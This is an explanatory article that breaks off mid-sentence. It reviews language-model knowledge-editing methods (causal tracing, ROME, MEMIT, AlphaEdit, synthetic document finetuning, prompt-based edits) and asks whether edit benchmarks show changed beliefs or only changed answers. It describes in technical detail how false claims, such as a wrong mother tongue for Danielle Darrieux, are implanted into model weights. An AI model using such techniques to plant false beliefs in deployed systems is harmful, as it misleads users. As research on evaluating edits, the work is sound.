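# Has a Language Model's Belief Been Changed, or Only Its Answers? What Model-Editing Tests Measure

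## What counts as a stored belief, and how models are edited

Model editing means changing what a trained language model says about a specific matter without retraining it from scratch. Developers want to do this because the world changes after training ends, or because a model repeats a particular mistake or gives out sensitive information. The field is young and grew fast. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, counted at least 17 papers on the problem in 2023 alone.

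Researchers usually describe a successful edit as a change in what the model knows or believes, but they mostly measure a change in its answers. How strong the answers are as evidence of belief depends on what "belief" could mean for a language model and on what an edit changes inside the model.

### A fact as a triple

Editing research mostly treats a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of such triples for testing edits, with 21,919 records. In record 0, the subject is Danielle Darrieux, the relation is mother tongue and the object is French. The requested edit changes French to English. English is the edit target, the answer the model should give after the edit.

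French is the correct answer. Darrieux (1917–2017) was a French actress and singer from Bordeaux, and a prompt example in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025) uses those facts to reject "English". CounterFact edits are deliberately false. A model initially gives the false object a low probability, so a switch to it is a large change that is easy to see. But Hase and colleagues point out that earlier work found it easier to inject a falsehood than to correct a model's mistake, so success on CounterFact is weak evidence that a method can fix errors.

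*CollabEdit* (2024) reprints the Darrieux record. The record contains the prompt for the edit ("The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is"), paraphrases preceded by an unrelated sentence, and prompts about other French speakers, such as Montesquieu and Léon Blum, for whom the answer should stay French. Most of the standard scores come from running a model on these prompts before and after the edit.

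A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each text. A change to the weights therefore affects every later user, while a change to only the activations lasts no longer than the text being processed.

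### What would make it a belief

Someone who believes that Darrieux's mother tongue was English will say so when asked, guess that she grew up among English speakers, and write to her in English. In this working sense, a belief is a state that shows in what its holder says, infers and does. Someone who answers "English" in a quiz but then writes to her in French has learnt the answer without acquiring the belief.

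Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this idea into testable conditions. They reject the argument that a system trained only to predict the next word cannot have beliefs, because tracking the truth may be a means to that goal. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans still track the truth in some domains. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept that language models may have nothing belief-like inside them.

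They propose looking for beliefs in the model's activations, all of which researchers can read and alter. The usual ways of finding out what a person believes, such as offering bets, fail on a system that cannot collect the winnings. They use a probe, a separate and usually simple model that reads the activations for a sentence and outputs whether the language model represents the sentence as true. A representation identified by a probe counts as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions.

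- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer. This is too weak alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy only, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences ("Paris is not the capital of France") to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.
- Coherence: the readings respect logic and survive rewording. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Plenty of things other than truth pass this test too, for instance "most Westerners believe it".
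- Uniformity: the same way of reading works for cities, numbers and people. There is some weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces text. The test is to interfere. If one pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, advice about a rainy day should get worse.

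Coherence and use apply easily to the Darrieux edit. After a real change of belief, the model should treat "Darrieux's mother tongue was not English" as false, and if it plans an interview with her, it should plan it in English. Accuracy fits less well because the edit is false by design. Researchers can check a probe's accuracy on unedited facts, but they must then trust it on the edited claim, where it should report a false belief if the edit worked. A larger gap is that Herrmann and Levinstein describe belief at a moment and decline to say how beliefs should fit together across a change of weights, such as an edit. Their conditions can be applied to the model before and after the edit, but they include no standard for a good transition.

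Hase and colleagues (2024) question whether a model has one set of beliefs to edit. A model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree, so it may have no view of its own and instead simulate whichever sort of speaker the context suggests. An edit such as "Darrieux, mother tongue, English" specifies no speaker or context, so it is unclear whose belief it changes, and the new answer may appear in some styles of text but not in others. However, the later training of chat models rewards truthful and consistent answers, which pushes them towards a single outlook, though nobody knows how far. Alternatively, a model may be more like a database, in which case keeping its contents consistent is the job of the people who maintain it.

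Even if a model has one set of beliefs, Hase and colleagues see no reason why a few steps of training on a single sentence should revise them sensibly. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and later training uses a fixed set of human ratings, so neither gives the model practice in revising its beliefs. They cite one sign to the contrary, which is that models in finetuning sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. A failed generalisation is therefore hard to diagnose. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating authors without aiming for consistency.

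Editing behaviour requires much less. The model just has to do or approve of something different in certain described situations. If a developer only wants "English" to come out after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the model can still say that she was born in Bordeaux. Ordinary practice fits this aim, since according to Hase and colleagues, model editing changes the output for one prompt from an old answer to a new one. The claim that an edit also changed what the model knows or believes needs further evidence.

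### Locate, then edit

The best-known editing methods overwrite a model's weights directly. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes them as first finding the components most responsible for recalling a fact and then modifying the weights there.

Meng and colleagues introduced the usual way of finding them, causal tracing. It runs the model three times.

1. The clean run processes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and keeps a copy of every activation.
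2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for her name, and the probability of "French" drops.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a clean activation at a chosen token and layer. The more the probability of "French" recovers, the more that spot matters.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the feed-forward outputs in ten consecutive middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 6.6 percentage points. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

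Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), builds on that picture. It treats one matrix W in one feed-forward network as a memory that takes in a key vector and returns a value vector. For Darrieux, ROME first finds the key: it runs her name after 50 short random snippets of text and averages the activation at the name's last token. Next it searches for a value. This is a vector v* that, when it replaces the network's output at that token, makes the model continue the prompt with "English". A penalty term discourages any v* that alters how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that she does not turn into something else altogether. The last step writes the pair into the matrix by solving

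$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where K and V are the keys and values already in the memory. The solution is a single formula:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

with C = KKᵀ, which ROME estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. In words, the new matrix returns exactly v* for Darrieux's key and disturbs the other keys as little as possible.

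The key represents Darrieux, not her mother tongue. The relation enters only through the search for v*, so other sentences about her are likely to retrieve the altered value too. *SWEA* (2024) reports how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed "Danielle Darrieux was born in" after this edit. It answered London when edited with MEMIT, a successor of ROME, and produced gibberish when edited with ROME. These are single samples. No step of the procedure draws inferences, although a London birth might be a fair one to draw from an English mother tongue. The procedure looks for any vector that yields the word "English", and the vector's other effects depend on luck and the penalty term.

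An edit also changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the follow-up paper that introduced MEMIT, reports the same for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Under the coherence condition, the two statements in each pair count as one belief.

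MEMIT's purpose was scale, since ROME writes one fact at a time. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, showed that the two methods pursue the same goal, which they call preservation and memorisation. ROME insists on the new fact exactly and does its best for the old ones. MEMIT turns both into errors and minimises their sum:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lambda\,\lVert \hat W K_0 - W_0 K_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat W K_E - V_E \rVert^2$$

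Here K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, K_E and V_E hold the keys and values of the whole batch of edits, and λ sets the weight of the old facts relative to the new. MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers. When Gupta and colleagues removed this spreading and compared single edits on 1,000 CounterFact facts, ROME and MEMIT got the same combined score on GPT-J, 92.34. Differences between the two in older comparisons may come more from the spreading than from the objective.

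AlphaEdit, the method that later work often treats as the state of the art, tries to escape the trade-off. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, observed that methods in practice weight the new facts heavily and let the old ones erode, above all when edits follow one another in sequence. They drop the preservation term and restrict the change Δ instead. From 100,000 Wikipedia triples they estimate K₀, work out which directions in key space those facts leave almost unused, and project Δ onto these directions with a matrix P. Then ΔP K₀ = 0, and so

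$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

which means that the edited matrix returns the old values for all the sampled facts. After 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 98.9% against 65.7% for MEMIT (efficacy being how often the edited model prefers the edit target on the prompt used for the edit). The protection has limits. It covers a sample, and since unused directions are never perfectly unused, Fang and colleagues count a direction as free once its eigenvalue falls below 0.01. On their measure of locality, which asks whether answers about similar subjects stay put, the model went from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after.

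All three methods divide facts into those to overwrite and those to keep, with no category for facts that should change because the edited one did. For the question of belief, this shared limitation matters more than the differences between the methods. If Darrieux's mother tongue was English, her mother probably spoke English. But a fact about her mother has a different subject, and therefore a different key, so the objective treats it as a fact to keep.

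### Does the edit go where the fact is?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the phrase "locate, then edit", that the method finds the stored belief and replaces it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, then used ROME to edit each one at a range of layers. Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

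Meng and colleagues had reported a good match between tracing and editing. They compared averages over many facts, and on average the middle layers do score well on both. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts and no longer found the match. For many facts, the traces were strongest at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME and MEMIT edits at layers 4 to 9 still succeeded. The team then looked for a link when the task was instead to erase a fact, strengthen it, or make the model give the right answer from the noisy input used in tracing. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

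As an explanation, they hypothesize that information builds up over the layers, and that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They note a difficulty with this, since shuffling a model's layers usually breaks the model. If the hypothesis is right, an edited model may still contain "French" in some form even when it prints "English". The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the figures are now dated.

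Later work has mostly supported the finding, though most of it still uses tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris under three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are weak evidence, but such variation is a problem for a method that must pick a single layer. *Moir* (2026) still chooses its layers by causal tracing, and found recall tightly concentrated in Qwen3 but spread widely in OLMo2, so the GPT-2 results do not automatically apply to newer models. Editing at a location is a more careful way to test it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) picked layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B by tracing, then ran MEMIT with the same 1,000 records on eight candidate bands. The 2026 study of diffusion language models also measures directly where edits work, separately from where tracing locates the fact. All this is good engineering, but a successful edit does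 not show that anyone found the belief and removed it.

### Training on documents from another world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on many generated documents that treat the new claim as true, without trying to locate where the model stores a belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes an SDF pipeline adapted from Wang and colleagues.

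The method begins with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For Darrieux this might say that her parents were English, that she learnt French at school in Bordeaux, and that French reviewers remarked on her accent. A language model then proposes types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises its drafts. Slocum and colleagues mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. They use LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Every synthetic document opens with a fixed tag that the model is not trained to predict.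 Without the tag and the web pages, the edited model brings up the new claim in reply to unrelated questions.

Unlike a triple, the universe context specifies what else would be different if the claim were true. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the context can specify whether the year is shorter or something keeps it the same length. This also makes an edit harder to judge, because a model that gives a correct consequence afterwards may have inferred it or learned it directly from the documents.

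Hase and colleagues doubted that more next-token prediction could amount to revising a belief, and SDF consists entirely of next-token prediction. Its advantage is that, like the training that first led the model to say "French", it uses many texts of many kinds that presuppose the claim. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit on belief depth, meaning how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and SDF did best. AlphaEdit edits single claims by replacing one object with another, so they had to break each universe context into single-sentence claims of that form.

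### Stating the claim in the prompt

The easiest way to edit a model is to state the new fact in the prompt. For example, the user writes that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then asks what her mother tongue is. A more elaborate version adds worked demonstrations, and *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) includes an example for Darrieux. Each demonstration gives a "New Fact" about some person, followed by a prompt and its correct completion. Some prompts repeat the new fact, and some reword it. Others concern a different person, and their completions keep the old answer: after the statement that Jan Wils's mother tongue is Italian, Johan Daisne is still a native speaker of Dutch. The new fact about Darrieux comes last. The demonstrations therefore show the model how to do what the standard tests measure: accept the new answer, apply it to paraphrases, and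 keep its answers about neighbouring subjects unchanged.

Slocum and colleagues used persuasion instead. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial chat model, write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), making each as convincing as possible. They kept the prompt that worked best for each claim.

Editing by prompt changes no weights. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model may update its beliefs for the length of a conversation, so the brevity of a prompt edit doesn't rule it out as a change of belief. But the model still has what it learned in training, which produced "French", and the prompt now contradicts it. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) studies how to reverse such edits while the prompt is still there, though anyone who controls the prompt can more easily delete the inserted sentence.

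## Scoring the edited statement and its paraphrases

Most editing papers first report efficacy and generalisation. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the edit target when tested on the prompt used for the edit, and generalisation is how often it does so on paraphrases of that prompt. Published efficacy scores are often close to 100%. An efficacy score depends on what text came before the prompt, whether the researchers gave the model part of the answer, where they cut off its output and how they compared the output with the target.

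Most of the prompts come from two datasets. CounterFact, the source of the Darrieux record, has sentences for the model to complete, while zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) has questions. zsRE began in 2017 as a dataset for extracting facts from passages of text, but editing researchers leave out the passage, so the model has to answer from memory. In zsRE's format, the Darrieux edit would be the question "What is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue?" with the answer "English", plus a rewording such as "Which language did Danielle Darrieux speak first?"

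### Three scoring rules

The prompt is x, the edit target is y* and the old answer is y. The target has n tokens, and p denotes probability under the edited model.

The most lenient rule compares two probabilities. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, define the goal of an edit this way: the edited model should assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. For a single prompt, the score is

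$$S_{\text{prob}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\,[\,p(y^* \mid x) > p(y \mid x)\,]$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is the usual rule on CounterFact. Suppose that after the edit the model continues "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" at 3%, "French" at 2% and "a" at 40%. The edit gets full marks, although the model would not write "English" next.

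The second rule uses teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the scorer appends the correct answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text, and reads off its prediction for each answer token. Every prediction therefore follows the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written itself. The score is the share of predictions that match:

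$$S_{\text{TF}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,\arg\max_t\, p(t \mid x, y^*_{<i}) = y^*_i\,]$$

Here y*ᵢ is the target's i-th token, y* with the subscript "<i" is the correct tokens before it, and arg max picks the most probable token. This is the usual scoring rule on zsRE.

In free generation, the model writes an answer ŷ unaided. Each new token follows the tokens that the model has already written, right or wrong, until it produces a stop signal:

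$$S_{\text{free}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\,[\,\hat y = y^*\,], \qquad \hat y_i = \arg\max_t\, p(t \mid x, \hat y_{<i})$$

Whichever rule supplies S, efficacy averages it over the prompts of all N edits, and generalisation averages it over each edit's set of paraphrases P:

$$\text{Efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S(x_j), \qquad \text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{x' \in P_j} S(x')$$

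"English" is probably a single token, so the mother-tongue edit can't show how teacher forcing affects the scoring of longer answers. An invented edit that moves Darrieux's birthplace to Stratford-upon-Avon can, assuming the model splits the name into "Strat", "ford", "-upon" and "-Avon". In this example, the edited model's top prediction for her birthplace is "London". With teacher forcing, the scorer marks that token wrong and supplies "Strat", after which the model predicts "ford", "-upon" and "-Avon" almost automatically. It gets three of the four tokens right and scores 75%. In free generation, it writes "London" and scores zero. An unedited model would probably also score 75% with teacher forcing, since completing the name requires no knowledge of Darrieux.

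Teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens, inflates the score only because the rule gives partial credit. If the scorer gave a point only when all n tokens matched, teacher forcing and free generation would give the same score on the first n tokens. A model that always picks the most probable token, and gets every token right under teacher forcing, also writes the right answer unaided. Under this stricter rule, the two methods would differ only over what the model writes after the answer.

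### Where the near-perfect scores came from

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the scoring common in earlier editing papers, which they call synthetic, with WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), their framework modelled on ordinary question-answering tests. They identified four reasons the older scoring inflates results.

- Input: the older scoring repeats the bare edit prompt. WILD puts a short instruction before it, "Please answer the question".
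- Generation strategy: the older scoring uses teacher forcing, and WILD uses free generation.
- Truncation of the output: the older scoring reads exactly as many tokens as the target has. WILD lets the model write until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker.
- Metric: the older scoring reports the share of matching tokens. In WILD, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, usually judges the whole answer right or wrong.

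In their worked example, the question is who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", and the target answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". With teacher forcing, the edited model predicts "Beyoncé", "Jean", "is", "Toby" and "Gad", and scores three out of five. Without teacher forcing, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit to provide realistic questions. Its 19,249 items come from three existing collections: Natural Questions (queries from Google users), TriviaQA (questions from trivia websites) and SimpleQA (short factual questions from OpenAI). One question is who Grete Stern was married to. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The team tested each model only on the QAEdit questions it had got wrong before editing, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 per model. For zsRE and CounterFact, they used established test sets of 10,000 records each.

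They edited three models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b) using six methods: MEMIT, a corrected version of ROME, FT-M, MEND, WISE and GRACE. FT-M finetunes part of the model on the target answer alone. MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes. WISE stores edits in a side memory and routes some queries to it. GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores edits in a codebook, which it uses when a prompt produces an internal state close to a stored one. MEND does not run on Llama-3-8b, so the averages cover 17 combinations of model and method. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

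| Dataset | Efficacy, older scoring | Efficacy, WILD | Generalisation, older scoring | Generalisation, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

The abstract's comparison of 96.8% with 38.5% matches the averages for Llama-2-7b-chat on QAEdit. QAEdit's harder questions explain little of the fall, because QAEdit and zsRE both score 95.6% under the older scoring, and WILD more than halves the efficacy on zsRE too. Efficacy fell least on CounterFact, where answers are often a word or two long, so teacher forcing may have revealed less of the answer. On CounterFact paraphrases, a few scores rose under WILD, for example from 42.2% to 49.1% for ROME on Llama-3-8b.

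Yang and colleagues also changed the four settings one at a time on Llama-3-8b. Put in sequence, their results show how much efficacy each change removes:

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older scoring throughout | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| And free generation, cut at the target's length | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
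| And a language model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| And no cut | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The bottom row is lower than the study's main results for this model, where ROME got 69.1% on QAEdit, so the size of each step is only approximate.

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. In their figures, the length matters more. For every method except GRACE, the largest loss comes in the last row, when the model has to stop by itself. On the bare question, when the model generates freely but its output is cut to the target's length, ROME's score falls only from 98.5% to 96.7%. When the output is no longer cut, ROME's score as marked by the judge falls from 95.4% to 47.8%.

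The text that the models write after the answer repeats it, adds something irrelevant, or spoils it. In one repetition, the first Nobel Prize in physics goes to "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and one spoiled answer reads "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These are defects for a user, but they are weaker evidence about the edited fact, because the judge's instructions count a repeated correct answer as incorrect. A model that wrote "English English English" about Darrieux would fail, although its answer had changed. WILD efficacy therefore combines whether the fact changed with whether the model still writes properly, and the score with the output cut short is also useful for judging the first.

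All these figures are for single edits. Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model in sequence and tested them all at the end. Average efficacy under free generation fell to about 10%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other five methods averaged about 3%. Much of this failure is missed under the older scoring. WISE on Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, got 80.2% with it and 19.5% without it. Batching the edits helped MEMIT only when it received all 1,000 at once, and no method exceeded 30% at any batch size. In a smaller run, the team gave MEMIT five batches of 20 edits and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first but then lost most of its effect, so later edits had damaged earlier ones. Later batches were also less successful from the start.

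The models in the study are now old and small, and Yang and colleagues left out editing by prompt. They describe the study as proof that the scoring problems exist, and their comparison of scoring rules on the same edited models supports this claim.

### Starting from a wrong answer

An edit should not be credited for answers the model already gave. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, tested an unedited Llama2-7B on three common editing datasets and found accuracies of 37.5% on zsRE, 47.4% on WikiData-recent and 61.4% on WikiBio. Editing with ROME brought the zsRE score to 96.9%, so the edits can account for about 59 points of it. FT-L, an older finetuning method, reached 53.8%, only 16 points above the unedited model. Some of the unedited model's 37.5% may not reflect knowledge. Huang and colleagues followed an existing evaluation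 set-up, and if it used teacher forcing, the unedited model was also credited for tokens like "-Avon".

Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, contains only questions that the tested model gets wrong, so efficacy before editing is 0%. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, removed those with several correct answers, such as the countries with which Canada has diplomatic relations, and turned the rest into questions. For each of three models, they kept the questions it answered wrongly, more than 12,000 in each case, and sampled about 2,000 of them.

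FT-M scored almost 100% on the three older datasets but only around 60% on HalluEditBench with Llama2-7B and Mistral-v0.3-7B, and MEMIT had a similar drop. CounterFact and HalluEditBench both use target answers that the model doesn't give before editing, but CounterFact's are false by design. HalluEditBench corrects the model's mistakes, which is closer to what developers want from editing.

Paraphrases need the same check, because a correct answer to one may predate the edit. Huang and colleagues found that an unedited model could get a fact wrong in one wording and right in another. Their generalisation score combines rewordings with yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. On this score, every method except stating the fact in the prompt did only slightly better than the unedited model or did worse.

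GRACE had the highest efficacy of any method on HalluEditBench and close to the lowest in WILD. The two studies used different questions and models, but the wording of the prompt probably explains most of the difference. HalluEditBench tested efficacy with the same question used for the edit, so the internal state matched the one in GRACE's codebook. WILD put an instruction before the question. Adding the instruction alone lowered GRACE's score on Llama-3-8b from 99.8% to 41.2%, with teacher forcing still in place. A codebook entry links one prompt to one answer, and efficacy on the original prompt can't distinguish such a link from a change in what the model believes about Darrieux.

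### Text before the question

In ordinary use, a question about Darrieux might come up halfway through a conversation about French cinema. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested whether edits still work when other text precedes the prompt. In one example, an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, but the model answers "Apple" again when the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before the edit prompt. The word "iPhone" receives the most attention, and when the researchers read off the model's provisional answer at each layer, "Apple" gradually reappears in the later layers. This is a single case, but it fits the hypothesis of Hase, Bansal and colleagues that an edit can override a stored fact without removing it.

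Park and colleagues built CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) from 21,782 CounterFact records. For each record, they looked up the Wikidata entries linked to the subject, the old answer and the new answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote sentences of at most 20 words, each containing one of these linked terms and leading into the edit prompt. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence about the old answer mentions FIBA, the international basketball federation.

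With nothing before the prompt, MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9% of the time. The effect of a preceding sentence depended on which term it contained:

| Term in the preceding sentence is linked to | Rare terms | Common terms |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| The old answer | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| The new answer | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Rare terms linked to the old answer lowered the success rate by far the most. Common terms apply to too many things to point the model back to a particular fact. Even sentences about the new answer didn't raise the success rate. For the final dataset, Park and colleagues chose terms that were rare and close in meaning to the answer. In a test on 5,000 records, the terms related to the old answer lowered MEMIT's success rate to 69.1%.

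The researchers chose the terms for how strongly they distract the model, so 69.1% is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for everyday conversation. Some of the sentences are also awkward, and the sentences averaged 3.4 out of 5 for coherence from an automatic grader. Park and colleagues accept this because, in their view, an edit should hold whatever comes before it. That standard seems right for a change of belief, since someone who thought Darrieux grew up speaking English wouldn't change their mind after a remark about the Académie française. It is less clearly right for a model that simulates different speakers, as Hase and colleagues suggest models may do, because the remark could be a sign that the speaker knows the real facts.

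MEMIT includes some protection against preceding text, since it computes each edit with several short snippets before the prompt. But these snippets begin with words such as "The", "Therefore" or "Because" and are unrelated to the fact. Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, instead uses snippets containing the subject, the old answer and the new one, and penalises differences between the internal states they produce. They report a much smaller loss from preceding text with CoRE, though they designed both the method and the test. They also found that the same sentence distracts a model more when it comes from the user than when it is part of the model's own reply.

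An edit can also become unstable without the answer changing, and a score that records only right or wrong does not detect this. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes tests that systematically vary the wording and measure the model's uncertainty before and after a single edit. Uncertainty rose consistently, both for methods that solve a least-squares problem, as ROME and MEMIT do, and for other methods that change the weights.

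### Which rules papers use in 2026

Free generation now appears in the main results alongside teacher forcing. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues reported efficacy, generalisation and locality under both rules. They score free generation by matching strings and add a language model's judgement in an appendix. They make their edits one after another and test only after the last one.

On 743 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 88.2% with teacher forcing and 53.8% in free generation. On paraphrases, it scored 82.0% and 45.1% respectively. MEMIT scored zero both with teacher forcing and in free generation. Fang and colleagues reported 98.9% for AlphaEdit, but they used CounterFact, another version of the model and a more lenient scoring rule, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who saw only their figure would expect much better results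 than AlphaEdit achieved here.

The choice of rule also changes how methods compare. Jung and colleagues propose GLIME, a method that combines editing with training on preferred responses and repeats some earlier edits. On MQuAKE-Remastered, a dataset for testing edits in multi-step questions, GLIME's efficacy was only 2.5 points higher than AlphaEdit's with teacher forcing (93.7% against 91.2%), but 22.6 points higher in free generation (83.0% against 60.4%). AlphaEdit's paraphrase score on the same dataset barely changed, at 49.7% with teacher forcing and 51.4% without. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't inflate every score, and subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct older results.

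If a model that said "French" before the Darrieux edit now said "English" in free generation, even when the prompt was paraphrased or preceded by a sentence about French cinema, the edit's developers could claim that the output had changed for this wording and its close variants. That may be enough for a product that only has to answer this question. But it wouldn't show that the model's belief had changed, because a person who had only learnt "English" for a quiz would also pass these tests.

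## Asking for the same fact in a different form

Every paraphrase of the Darrieux prompt mentions her by name, and the right answer to all of them is "English". A model can therefore pass with only a link between a name and a word, so that "English" becomes the likely continuation whenever Danielle Darrieux and language come up together. To expose the link, one needs questions about the same fact that call for a different response. Researchers have negated the sentence, asked whether a statement is true, and offered the old and new answers as lettered options. The expected response depends on the state of the model:

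| Question | Belief changed to English | Only a link from "Darrieux" to "English" | Belief in French intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother tongue is … | English | English | French |
| Her mother tongue is not … | French, or another language | English | English, or another language |
| True or false: her mother tongue is English | True | Unclear | False |
| Her mother tongue is (A) French (B) English | B | Unclear | A |

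A bare link between "Darrieux" and "English" might make a statement containing both words seem familiar to the model, and so true, or it might have no effect on whether the model replies "true" or "B". The negated prompt has a different weakness. A bare link would produce "Her mother tongue is not English", but a model that still believed her mother tongue was French could also write that sentence, because it is true.

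### Negating the sentence

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that locate-then-edit methods install links of this kind. They compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which someone adds faint noise to a picture of a panda until the classifier labels it a gibbon. The attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the label, whether or not it makes the picture look more like a gibbon. An editing method similarly looks for a small change to the weights that produces "English".

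They tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edits came from zsRE, MQuAKE, Wiki-Counterfact and a version of CounterFact. One Wiki-Counterfact edit, for example, gives the BBC as Carl Sagan's employer. They made 2,000 edits from each dataset, in successive batches of 100. They ran every edit in two versions. The positive version trains the model to continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", and the negated version trains it to continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with the same word. They then tested each version with both prompts and counted how often the output exactly matched the edit target. If the edits carried meaning, the score would be high when the edit and the prompt were both positive or both negated, and close to zero when only one was negated.

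AlphaEdit's scores on Llama-3-8B were:

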